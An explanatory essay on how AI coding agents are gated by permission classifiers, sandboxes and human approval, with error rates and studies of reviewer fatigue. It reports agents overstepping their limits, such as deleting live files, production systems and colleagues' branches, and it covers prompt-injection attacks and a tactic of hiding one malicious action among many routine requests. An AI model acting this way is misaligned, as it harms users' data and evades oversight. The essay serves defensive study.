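A programmer may give a coding agent a single instruction, such as fixing a bug, but the agent carries it out in dozens or hundreds of small actions. It searches the code, opens files, changes a few lines, runs tests, installs a missing package and sends the result to a shared server. The EU AI Act would classify the whole product by its intended use, but the agent's permission system assigns each action to a tier, which determines whether the action goes ahead at once or waits for approval.

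If a coding agent takes 300 actions to finish a job and a person spends ten seconds approving each one, approval takes 50 minutes of that person's time. The agent also has to wait whenever the person leaves the screen. Nearly all of the actions would be harmless, but one wrong command can delete a company's customer records.

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, used to ask by default before changing a file or running a command. Users who tired of the prompts could confine it to a sandbox, which limits what a program can touch, or switch off all checks. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, a March 2026 post by Anthropic, describes a third option, in which an automated classifier decides in place of the user. In practice, users had accepted 93% of the prompts.

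Anthropic has since made auto mode the default for individual and team plans, starting 14 August (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). Its documentation, *Choose a permission mode*, now describes auto mode as the built-in starting mode in the terminal and in the code editor VS Code.

### Three tiers in Claude Code

| Actions | Check | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Reading files, searching code, planning | None | They cannot change anything |
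| Creating or editing files inside the project folder | None | Checks would slow down routine coding, and the user can review edits through version control, which keeps earlier versions of the files |
| Everything else, such as running commands, fetching web pages, using outside services or changing files elsewhere | Classifier | These actions can do real damage |

The exemption for reading is only as safe as the third tier's check on what leaves the machine. Reading a file of passwords changes nothing, but the agent could then send the passwords to somebody. Sending them takes a command or a web request, which goes to the classifier.

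Users can add their own exemptions, such as one for a program that formats code. By June 2026, according to Anthropic, nearly half of the active users of the terminal version had done so, and many of their rules exempted a whole programming language such as Python. An agent can do almost anything with a Python program, so such a rule probably exempts far more than the user intended. Auto mode suspends these broad rules while it is running and keeps the narrow ones, but Anthropic concedes that its list of rules to suspend will never be complete. A narrow rule can also exempt a harmful variant of the command it was meant for, so users can choose to send nearly every command to the classifier, which adds delay.

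### What the classifier blocks

The classifier is a language model with a set of written rules. It aims to block actions that are irreversible or destructive, or that go beyond what the user has authorized. The March version had more than 20 rules in four groups:

- destroying data or sending it outside the organization;
- weakening security, for example by turning off logs;
- relying on things the agent has no basis to trust, such as code from an unknown source;
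- bypassing review or interfering with other people's work.

Anthropic adapted its examples from a log of its own incidents. In two of them, the agent went too far while trying to help. One user asked it to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of a project). The agent tried to delete the branches on the shared server, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. Another user wrote "cancel my job", and the agent picked the computing job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to a colleague.

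The current documentation from Anthropic sets out the order in which the classifier applies its rules:

1. Some actions are always blocked, whatever the user says. By default this covers sending confidential data outside.
2. A longer list of destructive actions is blocked unless one of the next two steps applies.
3. Listed exceptions release some of them.
4. A user's explicit request releases the rest, but only if it describes the exact action.

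A force-push overwrites the shared history of a project. Under the fourth step, asking the agent to "force-push this branch" authorizes one, but asking it to "clean up the repo" does not.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the contents of the files and web pages it has read. If the classifier received the explanations, an agent trying to finish a task might argue that a deletion is safe. Leaving out files and web pages also protects the classifier from prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent will read. Without this material, however, the classifier cannot trace where a detail came from. If the agent cancels job 123 and the user never mentioned that number, the classifier cannot determine whether the agent looked it up or made it up.

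Anthropic found that the classifier got worse at catching overeager behavior when it was also given the agent's messages and the results of the agent's actions. Showing it only the commands gave the fewest misses, but then it blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

Two further rules address problems that also arise in environmental review and merger control. The classifier treats a chain of commands as one action, so splitting a dangerous operation into harmless-looking steps should not help it pass. The classifier also checks a task when one agent hands it to another. The second agent receives the instructions in the same form as a user's request, so without this check, anything the first agent decided on its own would look authorized.

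### When a person gets control back

The agent normally keeps working after a block. It receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer way and not to work around the block. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. In an automated run with no user to ask, it ends the process.

Users can also write overrides that always trigger a prompt for a certain kind of command, even in auto mode. If the classifier doesn't return a usable answer, Claude Code does not run the action. For the category that is always blocked, users have to leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

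The system falls back to a person only when the classifier blocks actions, so the fallback cannot catch a dangerous action that the classifier allows. This is one reason Anthropic still advises people to personally review high-stakes changes to production systems (the live systems that customers use).

### Error rates on 10,000 actions

The classifier works in two stages. The first makes a quick yes-or-no decision and errs on the side of blocking. The second reasons at length about the actions the first has flagged and allows most of them. Anthropic measured needless blocks on 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions, and missed blocks on 52 real actions that had gone beyond what the user wanted.

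To illustrate the rates, suppose the classifier receives 10,000 actions, 10 of which are dangerous.

| | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Safe actions stopped | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Dangerous actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| Needless stops among 9,990 safe actions | about 850 | about 40 |
| Misses among 10 dangerous actions | about 1 | about 2 |

The second stage therefore removes about 810 needless stops and lets through about one more dangerous action. If each needless stop wastes ten seconds, the second stage saves a little over two hours for each extra miss. That saving would not justify the miss if a typical dangerous action destroyed two weeks of work. But the first stage alone would also bring the person back much more often. With 8.5% of safe actions stopped, an agent would reach the 20 blocks that bring the person back after about 235 safe actions, compared with 5,000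 when 0.4% are stopped.

The miss rate is the less certain of the two figures because it is based on only 52 examples. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic collected the examples from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it afterwards, so the sample leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed. In a separate test with 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data, the full system missed 5.7%.

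In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to, for example because the user had approved a similar action earlier. Anthropic tried to fix this by rewording the instructions, but every change it tried did more harm than good. It considers a 17% miss rate a large improvement for people who had switched off all checks, but arguably worse for anyone who carefully approves each action.

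In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) report an independent test of auto mode in April. They found that 36.8% of the actions that changed something fell in an exempt tier, where nothing caught the unsafe ones. Their workload, which they call a stress test, used deliberately ambiguous requests, and they say its error rates are not comparable with those from ordinary use.

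Anthropic has since given the classifier more information about the systems it protects. Anthropic reports that when Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real sessions, the classifier missed 12% of them before the changes and 7% after. Anthropic never had access to some of these attacks, so the improvement probably extends beyond the ones it had studied. Neither figure replaces the 17%, because the attacks were much more malicious than an agent's ordinary mistakes.

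Even a classifier that misses one dangerous action in six can be worth using, because each check costs so little. Suppose that a dangerous action does $500 of damage on average. A person who needs ten seconds per action and earns $60 an hour costs about 17 cents per check. Under the review rule from the first section, human review is worthwhile only if more than one action in 3,000 is dangerous, even if the person catches every dangerous action. If an automated check costs a tenth of a cent and catches 83% of dangerous actions, it is worthwhile when more than one action in 415,000 is dangerous. Automation therefore makes it worth reviewing many kinds of action that would not justify a person's time.

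### Where other agents draw the line

Other designs use different proxies, and they bring in a person at different points.

| | Claude Code in auto mode | Magentic-UI | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | Reading, and editing inside the project | Actions that are never irreversible, such as scrolling | Reading, editing and running commands inside the sandbox |
| A model decides | Everything else | Whether a person must approve an action that may be irreversible, such as clicking a button | Requests to leave the sandbox, if the user has turned on Auto-review |
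| A person decides | After repeated blocks, or where the user has asked for a prompt | Actions that are always irreversible, such as uploading a file, and those the model refers | Requests to leave the sandbox, by default |

Magentic-UI is a research prototype from Microsoft that can browse the web and write code. Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2025) explain in *Magentic-UI* that the prototype's developers label each type of action in advance as always, maybe or never irreversible. Only the "maybe" actions go to a language model, which judges whether each one is irreversible or harmful enough to need a person's approval. Scrolling is harmless on any page, so it doesn't need this check, but a click can open a menu or buy a plane ticket. The "always" label is crude, because the user has to approve every upload, even one to their own private storage.

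Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, relies first on its sandbox. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* explains that on a user's own computer, the operating system normally keeps the agent from using the network or writing outside the project folder. Codex can work within those limits without asking but needs approval to go beyond them. The sandbox restricts what an action can reach, so nobody has to predict whether a command is dangerous. Calls to outside tools need approval regardless of these limits if the tool's description marks them as destructive. Toolmakers classify their own tools this way, and the rule works only if they do so honestly.

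In April 2026 OpenAI added Auto-review, in which a second agent decides on the requests to leave the sandbox. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, illustrate it with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's own use:

- 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and had no review;
- 713 went to the second agent, which approved them;
- the second agent refused 7, after which Codex found a safer way in 4 cases and stopped to ask the user in 3.

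Under manual approval, all 720 requests would have interrupted somebody. The reviewer caught 90.3% of artificial examples of overeager behavior. OpenAI used different examples from those behind Anthropic's 17% miss rate, so the two figures don't show which system is better. Trębacz and colleagues also warn that red-teamers had misled the reviewer into approving commands, and that an agent hiding its intentions could do harm inside the sandbox, where the reviewer doesn't check actions.

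In one direct comparison of the two products, commissioned by Anthropic, Trajectory Labs tried 72 prompt injections ten times each. Anthropic reports that none of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. Most of that gap is due to the models, because the attacks almost never worked on the Claude models without auto mode either (0.09%). Without any restrictions, 19.03% of attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol, so the sandbox and Auto-review together cut the success rate by about two-thirds. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results.

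Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, surveyed 21 deployed agent systems as of April 2026. Sixteen let users limit what the agent can reach, 15 ask for approval during the run, and 14 let users write policies for the agent. Isolation ranges from Aider, a coding agent with no sandbox, to the version of Codex that runs in a container cut off from the network. Limits tend to loosen with use because each click on "always allow" relaxes them, and only two of the systems offered any way to tighten them again.

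Wang and colleagues also say that no deployed system trusts a language model alone to determine whether an action is safe, and they count no system that checks actions against the user's intent. This seems to conflict with auto mode, which Anthropic had launched in March and which relies on a model to make this check for most commands. The claim is more defensible if "alone" is read strictly, since users of auto mode can still set their own rules and get control back after repeated blocks. Their argument for keeping people involved doesn't depend on how many such systems exist, because it rests on the fact that a request such as "fix this bug" leaves out much of what the user would or wouldn't accept, and no model can recover information that nobody gave it.

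### What makes a good proxy for an action's risk

A command's name is a poor guide to the harm it can do, because a command that is routine in one place can be disastrous in another.

| Command | Routine | Harmful | What differs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send code to a repository | The team's private repository | A public repository | Destination |
| Reset files to the last saved version | Nothing has changed since | A day's unsaved work | Reversibility |
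| Delete a system and rebuild it | A test copy | The live system | Reach |
| Cancel a computing job | The user's own | A colleague's | Authority |

Reversibility is probably the best single proxy for whether an action needs approval, because a mistake that somebody can easily undo needs no review in advance. When Anthropic graded harm in past sessions, it gave 0 to a fully reversible action confined to the user's workspace, such as overwriting a scratch file, and 10 to irreversible harm across a whole company. Deleting rows from a production database scored 7. But the command alone is often not enough to tell whether an action is reversible. Claude Code now gives the classifier the current state of the files before a reset, so that it can account for unsaved work.

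An action is also reversible only as long as the means of undoing it survive. TechRadar's *'I broke something'* describes a developer who asked a Claude Code agent to rebuild a test copy of a project. The copy contained 614 folders that were links to the live files. The agent's cleanup followed the links and deleted 48,218 live files in under two minutes, along with the version control history that could have restored them. The story rests on a Reddit post that has since disappeared, but the weakness is real. Codex partly guards against it by making the folder that holds this history read-only. It also recommends letting the agent edit files only if the project is under version control, which makes reversibility a condition of the exemption.

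An agent can cause irreversible harm without damaging any files, for example by posting a secret on a public website. The destination of the data is the better proxy for this risk, and it is fairly easy to check against a list. OpenAI lets its own staff's agents reach expected websites, blocks unwanted ones and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. Claude Code by default trusts only the project folder and the repositories already linked to it, and it checks whether a repository is public before sending code there. In March, Anthropic's list of actions to block included sending changes directly to a project's main branch. Anthropic now allows this within the user's own repository, although the classifier still checks the content and looks more closely at branches with names such as "production".

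How far an action's effects reach often depends on the agent's access rights, which are not visible in the command. In October 2026 the Japanese trade site @IT retold the case of an Amazon engineer who wanted to fix a minor bug in a cost-reporting tool with Kiro, an AI coding tool. Kiro had an operator's permissions and deleted the production environment in order to rebuild it, which took the cost-reporting tool offline for 13 hours in one Chinese region. In another case, an agent from the software company Replit wiped a production database although the user had told it 11 times not to change anything. Wang and colleagues trace that accident to a sandbox that allowed the agent to write to production systems during development work. These accounts are second-hand, but they suggest that removing an agent's access is much more reliable than telling the agent not to use it.

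Anthropic's analysis of its misses indicates that authority is the hardest of the four to judge. Sometimes the action clearly doesn't match the request. When an Anthropic employee asked for read-only access to billing data, Claude tried to assign a role with full administrative control, and auto mode blocked it. More often, the request is vague and some users would have wanted the action. A classifier can't look up whether a user who said "clean up the project" meant to include a colleague's branch, the way it can look up whether a repository is public.

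## How carefully people review what agents ask them to approve

Only the user knows what they meant by "clean up the project", so an agent has good reason to ask. But asking helps only if the user reads the question, and people who have clicked "approve" many times tend to stop paying close attention to what they are approving. Anthropic and others call this approval fatigue.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that asking people to approve each action is "already showing strain", citing company responses to a United States government consultation. Microsoft argued that only higher-impact or uncertain actions should go to a person, while Perplexity and Anthropic named approval fatigue as a core weakness. All three companies sell agents and would benefit from interrupting their customers less often, so their opinions alone are not strong evidence.

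In the review rule from the first section, fatigue lowers d, the share of harmful cases that reviewers catch. The earlier break-even rate for a ten-second check, one dangerous action in 3,000, assumed that reviewers catch every dangerous action. If they catch far fewer, the check is worthwhile only where dangerous actions are much more common.

### One dangerous command in each session

The most direct measurement comes from a study Anthropic published in August 2026. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to work on coding tasks in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran.

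The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of them, or 89%. The published figures also show how far the two overlapped:

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The programmer Simon Willison pointed out that the classifier still misses 11% of the commands. The testers stopped only six of the 116 commands it let through, so having a tester check everything the classifier allowed would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%.

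At a detection rate d of 13.6%, a ten-second check is worth the time only if more than about one action in 400 is dangerous. The testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. At 5%, the break-even point rises to one action in 150.

Fatigue may not explain the whole decline. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late results come from different people. If testers who clicked through quickly also reached more prompts, they would be overrepresented in the late results. Fatigue also can't explain why testers missed about five in six dangerous commands near the start.

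Anthropic sells Claude Code and published the study when it announced that auto mode would become the default, so it had an interest in the result. The testers weren't working on their own code, and a wrong approval had no consequences for them. A developer with a month of unsaved work on the machine would probably be more careful, and would know better which files mattered. But people who know they are being evaluated may also pay more attention. Careful developers can probably do better than the testers, but to match the classifier they would have to catch more than six times as many dangerous commands as the testers did.

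### What developers do at work

In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. That figure alone doesn't prove carelessness, because if one prompt in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of them. When Claude Code presents a plan for a whole task before starting, users reject it 39% of the time. Many of those rejections presumably have nothing to do with safety, since a user may prefer a different design, but they suggest that people read plans closely enough to disagree with them.

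Anthropic found that 62% of users had at some point either switched off all checks or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off.

Anthropic also looked for actual harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. "Serious" means at least as bad as deleting rows from a production database.

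This comparison is weaker than the experiment. The sessions came only from users who had agreed to share their data, and a model graded the harm. Users also chose their own mode, and Anthropic's documentation now lists manual approval as best for sensitive work and unfamiliar code.

People who already worked that way would have used manual approval where mistakes do the most damage. The safety systems may also have flagged harmless sessions more often in one mode than the other, which would distort both percentages.

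Developers describe themselves as fairly careful. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered questions about permissions. Respondents could choose more than one description of their habits:

- 47.7% said they read requests carefully;
- 33.6% skim them;
- 20.6% approve by default;
- 33.6% have become less careful over time.

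Among Salerno and colleagues' respondents, 76.6% said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 63.6% said they do so when a request is unexpected. Only 13.6% of Anthropic's testers noticed a clearly dangerous command, far fewer than we would expect if those answers were accurate and applied to the testers. People may be more careful on their own machines, but they may also overrate their own attention. Salerno and colleagues think their estimate of the share who have become less careful is probably too low. Their respondents were volunteers, many from online communities about AI agents, so they may have had stronger views on permissions than most people.

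The interviews suggest why people stop paying attention. One developer complained of having to click something every ten seconds, which defeated the purpose of working faster. Another stopped caring once the requests began to look alike. Salerno and colleagues therefore warn toolmakers against treating repeated approvals as a lasting preference, since people may approve requests only because they are tired or facing a deadline. A system that learned from such approvals would permanently exempt similar requests from review.

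For *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files between February 2024 and March 2026. Of these, 158 involved confirmed harm to someone, and the rest described demonstrated attacks or weaknesses. Failures of user review contributed to 105 of the reports. In 80 of those, the user had let actions go ahead automatically, and in 31, the approval prompt did not show what the command would do, with some reports in both groups.

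An approval step can fail even when the user is paying attention. A prompt to run a setup script, for example, gives the script's name but not the code inside it, so the user can't make an informed decision. Public reports show that such failures happen, but they are a poor guide to how often, because people rarely post about times when a prompt helped them avoid losing files.

### A simulation of a tiring reviewer

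If attention runs out, sending more actions to a person could make a system less safe. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models this with a formula for the chance that a reviewer catches a dangerous action:

r = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

Here ℓ is the number of reviews so far and C is the reviewer's capacity. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches everything up to the 25th review, and then the chance of catching a problem falls by two percentage points with each further review. It is 60% at the 45th review and stays at 20% from the 65th onwards.

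Turan applied the formula to 125 sample actions, 83 of them labeled dangerous. An automated guard scored each action's risk, partly with a language model, and sent those above a threshold to the simulated reviewer. With a capacity of 25, the best policy was to send 64% of actions, which let through 42% of the dangerous ones (about 35). Sending everything let through 57% (about 47). The guard allows some dangerous actions when it sends only 64%, but when it sends everything, the reviewer uses too much fresh attention on actions with low risk scores.

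No person reviewed anything in this study, and the result follows from the assumed fatigue, as Turan says. Results from Anthropic's testers support the idea that attention declines, but the testers were far from perfect at the start. Two-thirds of Turan's sample actions were dangerous, whereas nearly all of a real coding agent's actions are harmless. The model is a reason to test whether fewer requests make people safer, but its percentages shouldn't be used to set a limit.

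It also illustrates how somebody who can influence an agent could bury one malicious action among many routine requests. In the simulation, when the guard sends 88% of routine actions to the reviewer, 50 harmless requests give the malicious one a 40% chance of approval. When the guard sends only 26%, the attacker needs about 100 harmless requests before the chance rises above zero.

### Fewer prompts or better ones

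Reducing the number of prompts may not be enough. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an assistant through a simulated day. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions, such as reading the user's bank transactions, went beyond the assigned task.

People who were asked to approve all 18 actions allowed 40.3% of the overreaching ones. A second group saw only ten prompts, because a model handled the rest, and approved 46.1%. A third group set rules in advance for four kinds of action, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They saw 10.9 prompts on average and approved 66.8% of the overreaching actions they were asked about. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most of the decisions themselves.

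Eighteen prompts are probably too few to exhaust anyone, so Yan's results don't show what would happen if a developer's 300 prompts fell to 30. Some approvals may also not have been mistakes, since a person might be glad of $12 travel insurance they hadn't asked for. Still, the experiment doesn't support the idea that people automatically review more carefully when they get fewer prompts.

The information in an approval prompt may matter more. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested requests whose danger could depend on earlier steps. In one example, a user wants an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. A hidden instruction makes the agent copy the raw invoices into a file, and the agent then asks to send the auditor that file. Because the recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, a conventional prompt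 doesn't reveal that the file contains raw invoices.

Eighty volunteers made 12 decisions each, half of them about malicious requests. Each person used one of four kinds of prompt:

| What the prompt shows | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
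| Those details, the user's original limits and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, assembled into a statement of the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people the relevant facts. The further gain from assembling those facts could be due to chance. The analysis was exploratory. Real users very rarely see a malicious request, so they would be less alert than people for whom half the requests are malicious.

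The best prompt, the assembled one, took twice as long to answer as the simplest, so it makes sense only if people answer fewer prompts. A person could answer about 49 assembled prompts, which caught 75.8% of unsafe requests, in the time needed for 100 simple ones, which caught 45%. If those rates held in practice, reviewing 49 requests with the assembled prompt would catch more unsafe requests than reviewing all 100 with the simple one, provided that the 49 included more than about 60% of the unsafe requests. An automated check that is even moderately good at identifying unsafe requests could select enough of them.

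### Larger reviews and high-stakes changes

Agents can ask for approval less often if users review a whole plan before the agent starts, or all its changes together at the end. Zhong and colleagues built a file system that holds an agent's changes aside until the user accepts them. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before with fewer interruptions. In eight of 11 tasks with hidden damage, the agent noticed and undid it. In the other three, the changes were still waiting for the user to accept or reject them.

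Reviewing a plan beforehand doesn't prevent the agent from making mistakes when it carries the plan out. A review at the end comes too late to stop a password from leaking, so the file system still requires approval before the agent reads sensitive files. An early mistake can also spoil all the work that follows. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) describes confirmation only at the end as the dominant practice among current agents, but its 48 participants preferred checks along the way, according to Salerno and colleagues.

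People can tire of large reviews as well. In the practitioner survey, 42.1% said they sometimes cut short or skip reading the agent's reasoning because of time, fatigue or too much information. One interviewee said that with three hours to deliver something, they would read nothing and just test whether the result worked. The high rejection rate for plans is encouraging, but it doesn't show how many dangerous plans people notice.

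There is a good case for fewer, larger reviews of routine work, where asking people to approve each action has worked badly and an automated check can cover the small steps. The case is weaker for high-stakes changes to production systems, which Anthropic still advises people to review personally.

The review rule supports this advice, even though the company's testers missed 86% of dangerous commands. An engineer earning $60 an hour who spends ten minutes checking each change to a live system costs $10 per check. If a bad change would cost $1 million, and the engineer catches only 13.6% of them, as the testers did, checking still pays for itself when more than one change in 13,600 is bad. An engineer who knows the system and sees three such requests a week should do considerably better than a tester on the fiftieth prompt of a session.

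An engineer may also catch mistakes that the classifier doesn't, and vice versa. Anthropic's experiment used clearly dangerous commands, which suit an automated check. The classifier's real misses came mostly from misjudging what the user had agreed to. The user is much better placed to correct that error, if the approval prompt makes clear what the agent is about to do.
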